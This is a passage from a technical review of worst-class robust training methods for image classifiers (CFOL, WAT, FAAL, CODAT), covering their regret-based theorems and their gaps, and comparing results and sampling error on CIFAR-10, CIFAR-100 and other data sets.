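The regret identity for the weight player shows that no class has a high average loss over the run if the weighted loss stays low. To show that the weighted loss does stay low, one also needs the regret of the model player. This is how much worse its sequence of parameters did than the best fixed parameters in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_k w_k^tR_k(\theta^t)\;-\;\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_k w_k^tR_k(\theta)$$

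Write $V^*=\min_\theta\max_kR_k(\theta)$ for the lowest worst-class loss that any model can reach, and $\bar w$ for the average of the weights over the run. The argument has four steps:

1. By the definition of the weight player's regret, the highest class loss, averaged over the run, equals the average weighted loss plus $\text{Regret}^w_T/T$.
2. By the definition of the model player's regret, the average weighted loss equals $\min_\theta\sum_k\bar w_kR_k(\theta)$ plus $\text{Regret}^\theta_T/T$.
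3. That minimum is at most $V^*$, because at every $\theta$ a weighted average of the class losses can't exceed the largest of them.
4. If each $R_k$ is convex, the averaged parameters $\bar\theta=\frac1T\sum_t\theta^t$ have a loss on each class no higher than the average of the losses along the way (Jensen's inequality).

Together, these give

$$\max_kR_k(\bar\theta)\;\le\;\max_k\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TR_k(\theta^t)\;\le\;V^*+\frac{\text{Regret}^w_T+\text{Regret}^\theta_T}{T}$$

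If both regrets grow more slowly than $T$, the averaged model approaches the optimum.

The averaging matters even in simple cases. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and two classes with losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$. The worst-class loss is lowest at $\theta=0.5$, where it is 0.25. If training alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, every model along the way, including the last, has a worst-class loss of 0.64. Each class's loss averages 0.34 over the run, and the averaged parameter, 0.5, is optimal. The argument above doesn't cover the last model.

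### How many samples it takes

The speed depends on how the players get their information. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) (not the group behind FAAL) worked out the rates for group DRO with convex losses between 0 and 1, bounded gradients and a bounded set of parameters. With $m$ groups and constants left out, they are:

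| Algorithm | Samples per step | Error after $T$ steps | Samples needed for error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from every group | $m$ | $\sqrt{\log m/T}$ | $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One sample, from a group drawn by its weight | 1 | $\sqrt{m\log m/T}$ | $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One sample, from a group drawn uniformly (Sagawa and colleagues) | 1 | $m\sqrt{\log m/T}$ | $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ |

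No algorithm can do better than order $m/\varepsilon^2$, so the first two are optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The uniform version has a worse guarantee because it multiplies each observed loss and gradient by up to $m$ to keep its estimates unbiased. In theory, it therefore requires 10 times as many samples for ten classes and 100 times as many for a hundred.

In the second row, the weight player uses Neu's version of Exp3. With ten groups and 78,125 steps, about the length of a CFOL run, the weight player contributes about 0.08 to the published bound. The rest of the bound is $2DG\sqrt{5/T}$, where $D$ measures the size of the parameter set and $G$ the largest gradient. Learning the ten weights is therefore a small part of the problem, and most of the difficulty is in training the model.

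These rates also apply to performance on new data, because the algorithms draw a fresh sample at every step. Training for 200 epochs reuses the same images, so after the first epoch the analysis would apply only to the training loss.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also found a subtle mistake in earlier proofs. Soma and colleagues (2022) had bounded the error for comparison weights fixed in advance. But the worst group depends on the model that training produces, so a valid proof has to hold for all groups at once. The same issue comes up in one of WAT's theorems.

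### What is left without convexity

The argument uses convexity twice. The fourth step needs it, but drawing one of the $T$ models at random instead of averaging their parameters avoids that step. The expected loss on every class then satisfies the same bound, although the model drawn can still be bad on some class. Averaging the parameters of neural networks has no such guarantee. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections does not change the function a network computes, but the average of the original and swapped networks generally computes a different function.

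The second use is harder to avoid. The model player's regret is small only if the player does nearly as well as the best fixed parameters. Gradient descent achieves this for convex losses, but on a deep network it can settle at parameters far from the best.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite several algorithms for DRO with non-convex losses, including those of Rafique and colleagues (2022) and Jin and colleagues (2021). Guarantees for non-convex problems usually concern convergence to a nearly stationary point. For the worst-class objective, a point is stationary if some weighted average of the loss gradients for the classes tied for worst is zero, so to first order, no small change to the parameters improves all of those classes at once. The worst-class loss at such a point can be high or low, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish a network with 10% worst-class accuracy from one with 40%.

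### CFOL's theorem

Pethick and colleagues avoid convexity with an assumption about the total number of errors. They take the zero-one loss and suppose that, for any sequence of classes and images, the network's total loss over $T$ steps is at most $C$. They also require $C\ge K\log K$, a mixing parameter of $\gamma=1/2$ and the step size $\eta=\sqrt{\log K/(4KC)}$. Draw $n$ of the $T$ models at random. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

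$$\max_k\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nL_k(\theta^{t_j})\le\frac{6C}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{4K\log\frac{2K}{\delta}}{T}}+\frac{(1+2K)\log\frac{2K}{\delta}}{3T}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\frac{2K}{\delta}}{n}}+\frac{2\log\frac{2K}{\delta}}{3n}$$

Here $L_k$ is the error on training images of class $k$ under an exact attack. The proof goes as follows:

1. The regret bound for Exp3 shows that the total estimated loss of any class is at most the Hedge-weighted total plus $\log K/\eta+4\eta KC$.
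2. Each class's sampling probability is at least half its Hedge weight, so the Hedge-weighted estimate at each step is at most twice the observed loss. Over the whole run this adds up to at most $2C$.
3. With the prescribed step size, the sum is at most $2\sqrt{4KC\log K}+2C$. Because $C\ge K\log K$, this is at most $6C$.
4. A Bernstein-type inequality, which limits how far a sum of random terms strays from its expected value, shows that the estimates are close to the true class losses. The proof splits the allowed failure probability among the $K$ classes, so the result holds for whichever class turns out worst.
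5. The same inequality bounds the extra error from keeping only $n$ models.

The strength of the theorem depends on how $C$ grows with $T$. If a linear classifier can separate the data, some learning rules make only a fixed number of mistakes however long they run, so $6C/T$ goes to zero. Pethick and colleagues take this case from Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of $CN$ steps to classify all $N$ training images correctly, while focused online learning needs about $C+N$, and CFOL needs about $C+K$ for the worst class. But if a network keeps misclassifying a fixed share of the attacked images, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and $6C/T$ doesn't shrink.

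The following arithmetic assumes that 40% of the attacked images that CFOL draws are misclassified over the run, with ten classes, $\delta=0.05$ and 10 million draws (200 epochs of 50,000 images, counting each image as a step):

| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| $6C/T$, as in the theorem | 2.4 |
| $2C/T$, before the simplification in step 3 | 0.80 |
| $2\sqrt{4KC\log K}/T$, before the simplification | 0.004 |
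| Noise in the estimated class losses | 0.005 |
| Keeping one model | 7.5 |
| Keeping 370 models | 0.19 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 2.4 gives no information. Without the simplification, the main part of the bound falls to about 0.80, but the total drops below 1 only if one keeps about 370 of the models. Pethick and colleagues argue that a small ensemble is enough because worst-class errors are large anyway, and that a single model suffices in practice. The second claim rests on their experiments, since the theorem guarantees nothing for one model.

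With these numbers, the theorem's step size is about $1.2\times10^{-4}$, but most of the experiments used $2\times10^{-6}$. At that smaller step size, the term $\log K/(\eta T)$ alone is 0.115 if CFOL updates its scores once per image.

Much of the looseness comes from step 2 and can be removed. With $\gamma=1/2$, half of CFOL's draws are uniform, so the error on its draws is the midpoint between the mean error over classes and the Hedge-weighted error. The Hedge-weighted error is therefore twice the error on the draws, minus the mean error over classes, and the proof drops the subtraction. If the error on the draws is 0.40 and the mean over classes is 0.35, the Hedge-weighted error is 0.45, not 0.80. With the theorem's step size, the worst class's average error over the run is then at most about 0.46. One can compute this bound from error counts recorded during training, without assuming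 anything about $C$. The bound is meaningful, but it covers only training images and the average over all models in the run.

### WAT's first theorem

Li and Liu prove their convergence theorem for validation losses between 0 and 1. If each class's average loss over the epochs is at least $1/(1-\eta)$ times its lowest loss, then

$$\max_k\min_tL_k^{\text{val}}(f^t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{k=0}^Kw_k^tL_k^{\text{val}}(f^t)+\frac{\log(K+1)}{\eta T}$$

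The left side can combine losses from different epochs, as in the earlier example with class losses of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1):

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Worst class, taking each class at its own best epoch | 0.1 |
| Worst class, averaging each class over both epochs | 0.5 |
| Worst class of the better single epoch | 0.9 |

WAT's theorem bounds the first quantity, but the loss of the model the user ends up with is the third. With equal weights in both epochs, the weighted loss on the right side of the theorem's inequality is 0.5. The inequality holds comfortably, even though each model fails on one of the classes.

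The proof contains a better result than the theorem. Before applying the condition on the lowest loss, Li and Liu show that

$$\frac{1-\eta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^TL_k^{\text{val}}(f^t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{j=0}^Kw_j^tL_j^{\text{val}}(f^t)+\frac{\log(K+1)}{\eta T}$$

for every class $k$. This bounds the second quantity in the table, the class's average over all epochs, and it needs no extra condition. They then use the condition only to replace the average with the minimum, which makes the result weaker.

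With ten classes, 100 epochs and the step size of 0.1 from the main experiments, the last term is 0.24. Li and Liu remark that a larger $\eta$ tightens the bound. This is true of the bound in the theorem, but the bound on the average loss also depends on the factor $1-\eta$. If the weighted loss is 0.5, the average loss of any class is at most 0.82 for $\eta=0.1$, 0.77 for $\eta=0.2$ and 1.10 for $\eta=0.5$. WAT uses the TRADES loss, which has no upper limit but can be rescaled. If all class losses stay below 5, the term is still 0.24 at $\eta=0.1$, but the factor in front of the average can fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

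Both inequalities concern only the weight player, so they don't bound the weighted loss itself or involve $V^*$. They don't show whether another training method could reach a much lower worst-class loss.

### Does the worst class generalize?

In a second theorem, Li and Liu bound the gap between the worst-class risk on training images and on new ones. For a loss between 0 and $B$, a training set $S$ with equally many images $S_k$ of each class, and every network $f$ in the family, they state that with probability at least $1-\delta$

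$$R_{\text{wc}}(f)\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{wc}}(f)+2B\max_k\mathfrak R_{S_k}+3B\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2|S|}}$$

$R_{\text{wc}}$ is the worst-class risk on new data, and $\hat R_{\text{wc}}$ is the same quantity on the training set. $\mathfrak R_{S_k}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of networks in the family can match random signs assigned to the images of class $k$. The last term accounts for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 0.058.

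The proof has a gap, and it is the one that Zhang, Bai and colleagues warn about. Li and Liu apply a known bound to each class, which holds with probability $1-\delta$ for that class, and then take the maximum over classes. But all $K$ bounds have to hold together. With $\delta=0.05$ and ten independent samples, the probability of that could be as low as $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of the classes, repairs the proof by replacing $\log(2/\delta)$ with $\log(2K/\delta)$. The correction is modest for ten classes and larger for a hundred:

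| Data set | Sampling term as published | With the union bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (5,000 images per class) | 0.058 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-100 (500 images per class) | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The complexity term is a bigger obstacle. If the family of networks could produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the attacked training images, the Rademacher complexity of the zero-one loss would be 1/2. Twice that is 1, the largest value the loss can take. The true complexity may be lower because attacked images are harder to fit than clean ones, but Li and Liu don't calculate it for a deep network.

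They do evaluate the bound for linear classifiers, and there the training term is

$$\frac{K}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}E_i$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if image $i$ is misclassified or too close to the boundary under attack. This is $K$ times the average error, as though all the errors fell in one class. With ten classes and an average error of 40%, it equals 4. Since only the average enters, the bound gives no credit for spreading the errors more evenly, which is the purpose of WAT.

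The second theorem holds for every $f$ in the family at once, regardless of how it was trained, although Li and Liu claim that these theorems hold only for methods that minimize the worst-class risk. A network from standard adversarial training therefore gets the same guarantee, usually with a higher $\hat R_{\text{wc}}$ on the right-hand side of the bound.

More recently, Birrell and Shen prove bounds in both directions for their combination of image perturbation and reweighting of single images. With high probability, the lowest DRO loss attainable on the training set is close to the lowest attainable on the full distribution. In the version without reweighting, with 50,000 images and losses of at most 1, the bound's sampling error term is only about 0.005 at the 95% level. As in WAT's bound, there is also a complexity term, which shrinks to zero only under suitable conditions on the family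 of models. The results apply to exact minimizers, which gradient descent may not find, and to an uncertainty set built from single images rather than classes.

### FAAL's theorem

Zhang and colleagues state that FAAL's worst-case loss is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under an unknown shift in class proportions. With $n$ samples and the class weights within a KL divergence of $\tau$ from uniform, their theorem reads

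$$\Pr\big(\mathcal L_{\text{FAAL}}>\mathcal L\big)\;\ge\;1-e^{-\tau n+O(n)}$$

The notation $O(n)$ stands for any term that grows no faster than a constant times $n$, such as $2\tau n$. With that term, the right side would be $1-e^{\tau n}$, which is negative, so the theorem as printed guarantees nothing.

The $O(n)$ is probably a misprint. Zhang and colleagues take their approach from a theorem by Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, where the exponent is $-rn+O(1)$. The $O(1)$ term stays bounded while $rn$ grows, so that guarantee approaches certainty as $n$ increases. The exponent comes from a general property of KL balls around observed data. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) explains that the radius of the ball equals the rate at which the probability of the real cost exceeding the predicted cost falls with the number of samples.

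Correcting the exponent doesn't rescue the theorem, because the two balls contain different things. Bennouna and colleagues put a ball around the distribution of the training data itself, while FAAL's ball contains only class weights. What FAAL's theorem could prove depends on what separates $\mathcal L$ from the training loss:

- **Nothing.** Zhang and colleagues define $\mathcal L$ as the plain average of the class losses. If these are the same class losses as in $\mathcal L_{\text{FAAL}}$, then $\mathcal L_{\text{FAAL}}\ge\mathcal L$ always holds, because uniform weights belong to the ball. No probability is involved.
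- **Different class proportions.** The inequality then holds if the new proportions lie within the ball, and more samples don't help if they lie outside it. With class losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and $\tau=0.5$, the worst-case loss is about 0.70, but a test set made up only of the hardest class has a loss of 0.8.
- **New images.** Class weights can't account for these, and they have no effect once a network has zero loss on every training image.

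Bennouna and colleagues handle the last case by letting the worst-case distribution put a probability of up to $1-e^{-r}$ on images outside the training set, where $r$ is the radius. When $r=0.1$, a network with zero training loss therefore still has a worst-case loss of 9.5% of the maximum. That would be too low to bound the test loss of a network with 50% test error, so the guarantee can't be effective at every sample size. The constant hidden in $O(1)$ depends on the size of the space of possible images, which is very large.

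In CIFAR-10 experiments, the method reduced overfitting. After 200 epochs, robust test error was 49.6%, compared with 53.9% for standard adversarial training. The best checkpoint of standard training did better than either, at 46.8%. The method weights individual images, so this evidence doesn't carry over to FAAL's class weights.

FAAL's use of two different losses causes a further problem. In the earlier example of two classes with average cross-entropies of 0.80 and 2.31, FAAL gives more weight to the first. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted cross-entropy is 1.25, while the plain average is 1.56. FAAL's training loss can therefore be lower than the plain average loss, so it is not always an upper bound on that average.

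For CODAT, Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite a result by Namkoong and Duchi (2017) that DRO with a chi-squared ball acts like a penalty on variance and improves generalization. That result concerns the variance across individual examples, which determines how far a sample average tends to be from the true average. CODAT's penalty has the same form but measures the spread between classes, so we can infer little about sampling error from it.

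### What the theorems still justify

The guarantees for the class weights carry over to deep networks better than the rest. Hedge and Exp3 have low regret against any sequence of bounded losses, so this part of the argument holds even though the network is non-convex and gradient descent trains it on a smooth surrogate loss. A class therefore can't keep a high average loss over the run while the Hedge-weighted loss stays low. If a class remains weak under CFOL with a well-chosen step size, the likely cause is that the network can't learn it or doesn't generalize, and a better rule for the weights would probably not help much.

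CFOL's proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it also applies to errors under PGD, which only approximates the strongest possible attack. The resulting bound covers only errors under PGD. A stronger attack can find many more, as AutoAttack did in the worst class of the standard model.

Using a single final model is the hardest gap to close with theory. CFOL's theorem would support a system that picks one of several hundred saved networks at random for each image, or, with a weaker guarantee, a vote among them. A vote can be wrong only if at least half of the networks are wrong, so its robust error is at most twice their average robust error. But voting requires running hundreds of networks on each image, which few people would do.

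For a single network, a test set gives a much stronger guarantee than any of these theorems. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. Hoeffding's inequality, with a union bound over the ten classes, gives 95% confidence that every class's true error rate under a fixed attack is at most 5.2 percentage points above its measured rate. This holds for any network and training method, provided that nobody used the test images to train the network or to choose among epochs.

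## How much does the worst class gain, and what does it cost?

On CIFAR-10, the four methods raised worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 8 to 21 percentage points over the baselines in their own papers. Changes in average robust accuracy ranged from a 2.6-point drop to a 2.7-point gain. Much of this variation comes from differences between the baselines, and some comes from choices unrelated to the objective, such as which epoch's model to keep. On CIFAR-100, the worst-class gains amount to one to four test images.

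### The main results on CIFAR-10

Each row compares a method with a baseline from the same paper, under AutoAttack and the usual limit of 8/255.

| Method and network | Baseline: average (worst class) | Method: average (worst class) |
|---|---|---|
| CFOL, ResNet-18 | Standard: 46.4% (12.6%) | 44.4% (20.7%) |
| WAT, ResNet-18 | TRADES: 48.6% (21.7%) | 46.0% (30.1%) |
| FAAL, Preact-ResNet-18 | Standard: 47.4% (12.9%) | 49.1% (33.7%) |
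| CODAT, ResNet-18 | Standard: 47.0% (18.8%) | 46.6% (32.3%) |
| WAT, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | TRADES: 51.2% (20.9%) | 49.1% (30.7%) |
| FAAL fine-tuning, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | Standard: 52.5% (24.4%) | 50.8% (35.7%) |
| CODAT, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | Standard: 47.5% (22.3%) | 50.2% (33.4%) |

The average understates how much accuracy the other classes lose, because it includes the worst class's gain. The ten classes are equal in size, so their changes add up to ten times the change in the average. The formerly worst class must have gained at least as much as the worst-class figure rose, since every class is now at or above the new minimum. With ResNet-18, CODAT's average fell by 0.44 points, a total of 4.4 over the ten classes, while the formerly worst class gained at least 13.5. The other nine therefore lost at least 17.9 points in total, or about 2.0 each on average. The same calculation for the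 small networks gives an average loss of at least 3.8 points per class for WAT, 3.1 for CFOL and 0.4 for FAAL, even though FAAL's overall average rose.

As expected, the weakest classes gained the most. Pethick and colleagues found that CFOL raised cats and deer to about the level of birds and dogs. Zhi and colleagues found that CODAT also helped cats and deer most, while some of the strongest classes lost a little.

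Accuracy on clean images changed less for most of the methods. For the small networks in the table, WAT lowered average clean accuracy from 82.1% to 81.0% and FAAL lowered it from 82.7% to 82.2%, but both improved the worst class's clean accuracy. CODAT had the largest drop in the average, from 83.8% to 80.6%, and its worst class gained only one point. Most of CODAT's loss relative to standard training is therefore in clean accuracy, which a comparison of robust accuracy alone leaves out.

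CFOL's worst-class accuracy drops from 32.0% under PGD-20 in the main comparison to 20.7% under AutoAttack, but the two results seem to come from different networks. The CFOL network tested with AutoAttack has a worst-class accuracy of 73.9% on clean images, compared with 68.3% in the main comparison, while the standard network has the same clean figures in both. Part of the drop may therefore come from the change of network rather than the stronger attack.

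Pethick and colleagues also tested CFOL with a larger perturbation limit of 12/255, with an older network design called VGG-16, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs (evaluated with AutoAttack). Worst-class accuracy again rose, by 7.7 to 11.3 points, and average accuracy again fell, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. On a Wide-ResNet-34-10 with $\gamma=0.8$, CFOL reached 55.2% average and 32.8% worst-class accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 54.9% and 25.9% for a larger network that others had trained with standard adversarial training. For this comparison, Pethick and colleagues chose CFOL's training epoch using the test images, because the pretrained networks had been selected that way too.

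### The baseline moves more than the methods do

Three of the papers train a small residual network with standard adversarial training and test it with AutoAttack. Their average accuracies are close, between 46.4% and 47.4%, but their worst-class accuracies are 12.6%, 12.9% and 18.8%. A new method with a worst-class accuracy of 25% could claim a gain of about 12 points against one paper's baseline and 6 against another's. The training setups differ in length, number of attack steps and the penalty on large weights, and nobody has worked out which of these matters.

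The larger network has a similar problem with its average. Zhang and colleagues start from a standard Wide-ResNet-34-10 that averages 52.5% under AutoAttack, but the one Zhi and colleagues trained averages only 47.5%. CODAT's average of 50.2% is 2.7 points above the weaker baseline but 2.3 points below the stronger one, so I would not count it as evidence that the worst class can improve without lowering the average.

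By contrast, three teams got nearly the same results with WAT. Li and Liu reported 46.0% average and 30.1% worst-class accuracy with ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues got 46.2% and 30.7% with the slightly different Preact-ResNet-18, and Zhi and colleagues got 46.8% and 30.9%. The latter two teams were comparing WAT with their own methods, so they had no reason to overstate its accuracy.

Zhi and colleagues also re-ran CFOL from its public code. It reached 43.0% average and 22.1% worst-class accuracy, close to the original 44.4% and 20.7%. But CFOL's worst-class gain fell from 8.1 points to 3.3, because their standard network had higher worst-class accuracy than the original one.

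The re-run also casts doubt on gains measured with PGD alone:

| Method | Worst class under PGD-100 | Worst class under AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 18.8% | 3.2 |
| CFOL | 32.3% | 22.1% | 10.2 |
| WAT | 36.3% | 30.9% | 5.4 |
| CODAT | 37.3% | 32.3% | 5.0 |

CFOL gained 10.3 points over standard training under PGD-100, but about two thirds of that gain disappeared under AutoAttack. The gains of WAT and CODAT also shrank, on a smaller scale. In the original CFOL experiments, the standard network dropped about as much as CFOL did under AutoAttack, so it isn't settled that the method's gains shrink this way. Still, these results are a good reason to ignore worst-class gains reported without an AutoAttack figure.

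The safest way to rank the methods is to compare results within a single paper. Zhi and colleagues report CFOL well behind WAT and CODAT slightly ahead of it. Zhang and colleagues report FAAL three points ahead of WAT. Neither paper compares FAAL with CODAT, so their figures of 33.7% and 32.3% are not a reliable basis for ranking them.

Part of FAAL's lead may come from parameter averaging, which Zhang and colleagues turned on together with the class weights after epoch 100 of 200. CFA, a competing method that also averages its parameters, had the highest average robust accuracy in the comparison, at 50.1%. Parameter averaging could therefore explain why FAAL's average robust accuracy was higher than that of standard training. Testing this would require training a standard network with the same parameter averaging and equal class weights.

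### How much comes from choosing a better epoch?

Choosing the epoch by worst-class rather than average accuracy on held-out images improved the standard network's results on its worst class without any change to the objective. Pethick and colleagues also tried this selection method with CFOL. The figures are for CIFAR-10 under PGD-20.

| Epoch chosen by | Standard: average (worst class) | CFOL: average (worst class) | CFOL's worst-class gain |
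|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy | 51.4% (23.5%) | 50.1% (32.0%) | 8.5 points |
| Worst-class robust accuracy | 49.1% (28.6%) | 49.4% (32.6%) | 4.0 points |

Changing the rule for choosing which epoch to keep raised the standard network's worst-class accuracy by 5.1 points, but CFOL's by only 0.6. So in this experiment, keeping a different epoch was enough to give standard training more than half of CFOL's advantage.

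Replacing standard training with CFOL, with the rest of the setup unchanged, gains the worst class an estimated 8.5 points. If the baseline would also have been selected for the worst class, the gain is 4.0 points, which is the better measure of what the objective itself contributes.

CFOL with ordinary selection still had higher accuracy than standard training with worst-class selection, both on average (50.1% against 49.1%) and on the worst class (32.0% against 28.6%). Selecting for the worst class lowered the standard network's average accuracy by 2.3 points, more than switching to CFOL did.

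Selection doesn't help every method. For LCVaR, the version of conditional value at risk that weights classes, worst-class accuracy rose only from 24.4% to 24.5%. Pethick and colleagues ran the test only with PGD-20, so it is unclear how much of CFOL's gain under AutoAttack would remain against a better-selected baseline.

The other papers don't allow the same separation. Li and Liu say they performed model selection for every method, which is fairer than doing it only for WAT, but their printed selection rule is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues report each method's "best results" in the training-from-scratch comparison. If that means the epoch that scored best on the test images, the figures are somewhat too high, and the best average accuracy and the best worst-class accuracy could come from different epochs. Zhi and colleagues' training settings include no rule for choosing an epoch. FAAL's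 and CODAT's gains over standard training are larger than CFOL's, so a 5-point improvement in the baseline wouldn't erase them, though it could remove a sizeable part.

### Two epochs of fine-tuning

FAAL can also repair a network that someone has already trained. Zhang and colleagues took the four Wide-ResNet-34-10 networks described earlier and trained each for two more epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 in the first and 0.001 in the second. They also tried a version that adds the weight perturbation used in TRADES-AWP. Under AutoAttack, average and worst-class accuracy changed as follows:

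| Starting network | Before | After FAAL | After FAAL with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.5% (24.4%) | 50.8% (35.7%) | 52.5% (36.9%) |
| TRADES | 52.5% (23.2%) | 50.9% (35.3%) | 52.5% (35.4%) |
| MART | 51.0% (22.0%) | 48.6% (34.0%) | 50.3% (36.4%) |
| TRADES-AWP | 56.2% (25.8%) | 49.9% (30.6%) | 53.9% (37.0%) |

For the first three networks, plain FAAL raised worst-class accuracy by 11 to 12 points and lowered average accuracy by about 2 points. This roughly matches the best results from training a large network from scratch, and it takes a small fraction of the computation. An older reweighting method, FRL, needed 80 epochs to reach worst-class accuracies of 33.1% on the standard network and 35.4% on the TRADES one.

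The fourth network got part of its robustness from weight perturbation, which plain FAAL fine-tuning left out. Its average fell by 6.3 points, and the worst class gained only 4.8. Putting the perturbation back recovered most of the drop. Even two epochs seem to be enough to undo some of what the original training achieved, so fine-tuning should probably keep whatever made the network robust.

The main comparison lacks a control run of two epochs of ordinary adversarial training from the same starting point, with equal class weights. This matters most for the TRADES networks, because plain FAAL fine-tunes them with cross-entropy, a different loss from the one they were trained on. Clean accuracy on the TRADES network rose from 84.9% to 86.0%, so the fine-tuning did more than shift accuracy between classes. If two epochs at a low learning rate change worst-class accuracy by a few points in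 either direction even without FAAL, some of the 11-point gain is not due to FAAL. I doubt that this explains most of the gain, since all four networks improved.

Two epochs are enough to produce the gain, and a network is unlikely to learn many new features in that time. Much of it therefore probably comes from the class weights making the network answer "cat" more often. This would fit the losses in the other classes, which are at least 3.1 points each for the standard network.

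### How precisely can the test set measure one class?

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If a network's true robust accuracy on a class is $p$, the accuracy measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=1000$, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two networks is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2 points here. The table applies this formula to some of the main comparisons, treating the two measurements in each as independent.

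| Comparison of worst-class accuracies | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| CFOL (20.7%) and standard (12.6%), AutoAttack | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| CFOL (32.6%) and standard (28.6%), both selected for the worst class, PGD-20 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| FAAL (33.7%) and WAT (30.7%), AutoAttack | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| CODAT (32.3%) and WAT (30.9%), ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| CODAT (33.4%) and WAT (30.3%), Wide-ResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | 3.1 | 2.1 |

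The first table's gains over standard training are far too large to be sampling noise, but the differences among WAT, FAAL and CODAT are all under two standard errors. CODAT's lead over WAT on the small network, for example, is 14 images out of 1,000.

Treating the measurements as independent overstates the standard error of the difference if the networks fail on many of the same images. Suppose two networks have the same worst class and disagree on 150 of its images, with one right on 82 and the other on the remaining 68. The difference is again 1.4 points, but the standard error is only 1.2 points. Authors could show how much the failures overlap by publishing which images each network gets right. However, these standard errors cover only the variation from the choice of test images. Retraining with a different random seed adds further variation, which is often larger for the worst class.

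The average is more precise because it uses all 10,000 test images. Its standard error is at most 0.5 points for one network and 0.7 for the difference between two networks. WAT's 2.6-point drop in the average is therefore real, at least for that pair of networks, but CODAT's 0.4-point drop could easily be due to chance.

Worst-class accuracy is also slightly biased against methods that even out accuracy across classes. It is the lowest of ten measurements, and the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to fall below the true minimum. If cats and deer both have a true accuracy of 32%, the lower of their two measured accuracies will be about 31.2% on average. There is almost no bias when one class is far behind the rest, as in standard training.

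### CIFAR-100 and the other data sets

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so worst-class accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point. All four methods report a gain:

| Method and attack | Baseline: average (worst class) | Method: average (worst class) |
|---|---|---|
| CFOL, PGD-20 | Standard: 28.2% (0%) | 25.2% (4%) |
| WAT, AutoAttack | TRADES: 23.6% (1%) | 22.9% (3%) |
| FAAL with TRADES, AutoAttack | TRADES: 23.6% (1%) | 23.6% (3%) |
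| CODAT, AutoAttack | Standard: 22.2% (1%) | 22.9% (2%) |

In a sample of 100 images from a class, a rise from 1% to 3% means two more images classified correctly. A class with a true accuracy of 3% would score 1% or less in about 19% of such samples, so this difference alone is very weak evidence.

Taking the minimum over so many classes makes the worst-class figure even less reliable. If the ten weakest classes all had a true accuracy of 5%, the lowest of their measured accuracies would be about 2% on average. A method could raise every weak class by a point or two without visibly changing the worst-class figure, or appear to double it by luck.

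The figures for WAT show how unstable this is. Zhang and colleagues list it at 22.9% average and 3% worst-class accuracy. (Their TRADES figures match Li and Liu's to the second decimal, so they may have copied the WAT row too instead of rerunning WAT.) Zhi and colleagues ran WAT themselves and got 26.0% and 1%. On worst-class accuracy, WAT ties for first place in Zhang and colleagues' paper but does not improve on standard training in Zhi and colleagues' paper.

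A wider group of weak classes gives a steadier measure. Pethick and colleagues report the average over the weakest fifth of the classes, which on CIFAR-100 covers 2,000 test images. CFOL raised this average from 6.5% to 7.7% under attack, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points. On clean images the average rose from 27.1% to 35.5%. CFOL's average robust accuracy over all classes fell by 3.0 points, several times its standard error. The CIFAR-100 results are therefore strong evidence that CFOL lowers average robust accuracy, but not that it helps the weakest classes under attack.

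On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CFOL also lowered average robust accuracy, from 23.5% to 20.2%, and raised worst-class accuracy, from 0% to 2%. Average accuracy over the 123 weakest classes was higher with CFOL too, so the benefit extended well beyond a single class.

Results on ten-class data sets are clearer, though not all consistent. On STL-10, a set of photographs with 800 test images per class, Pethick and colleagues found that CFOL raised average accuracy under PGD-20 from 36.9% to 37.6% and worst-class accuracy from 5.9% to 12.3%. When Zhi and colleagues ran CFOL on STL-10 and tested it with PGD-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, but average accuracy fell from 36.9% to 26.5%. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, CFOL did worse than standard training on both measures under AutoAttack, with average accuracy of 37.0% against 47.3% and worst-class accuracy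 of 27.6% against 31.9%.

Zhi and colleagues used the class step size and mixing that Pethick and colleagues had chosen for CIFAR-10, but trained for 100 epochs instead of 200. Poorly suited settings may explain the bad results, but the results are still a reason for caution when applying CFOL to new data with the default settings.

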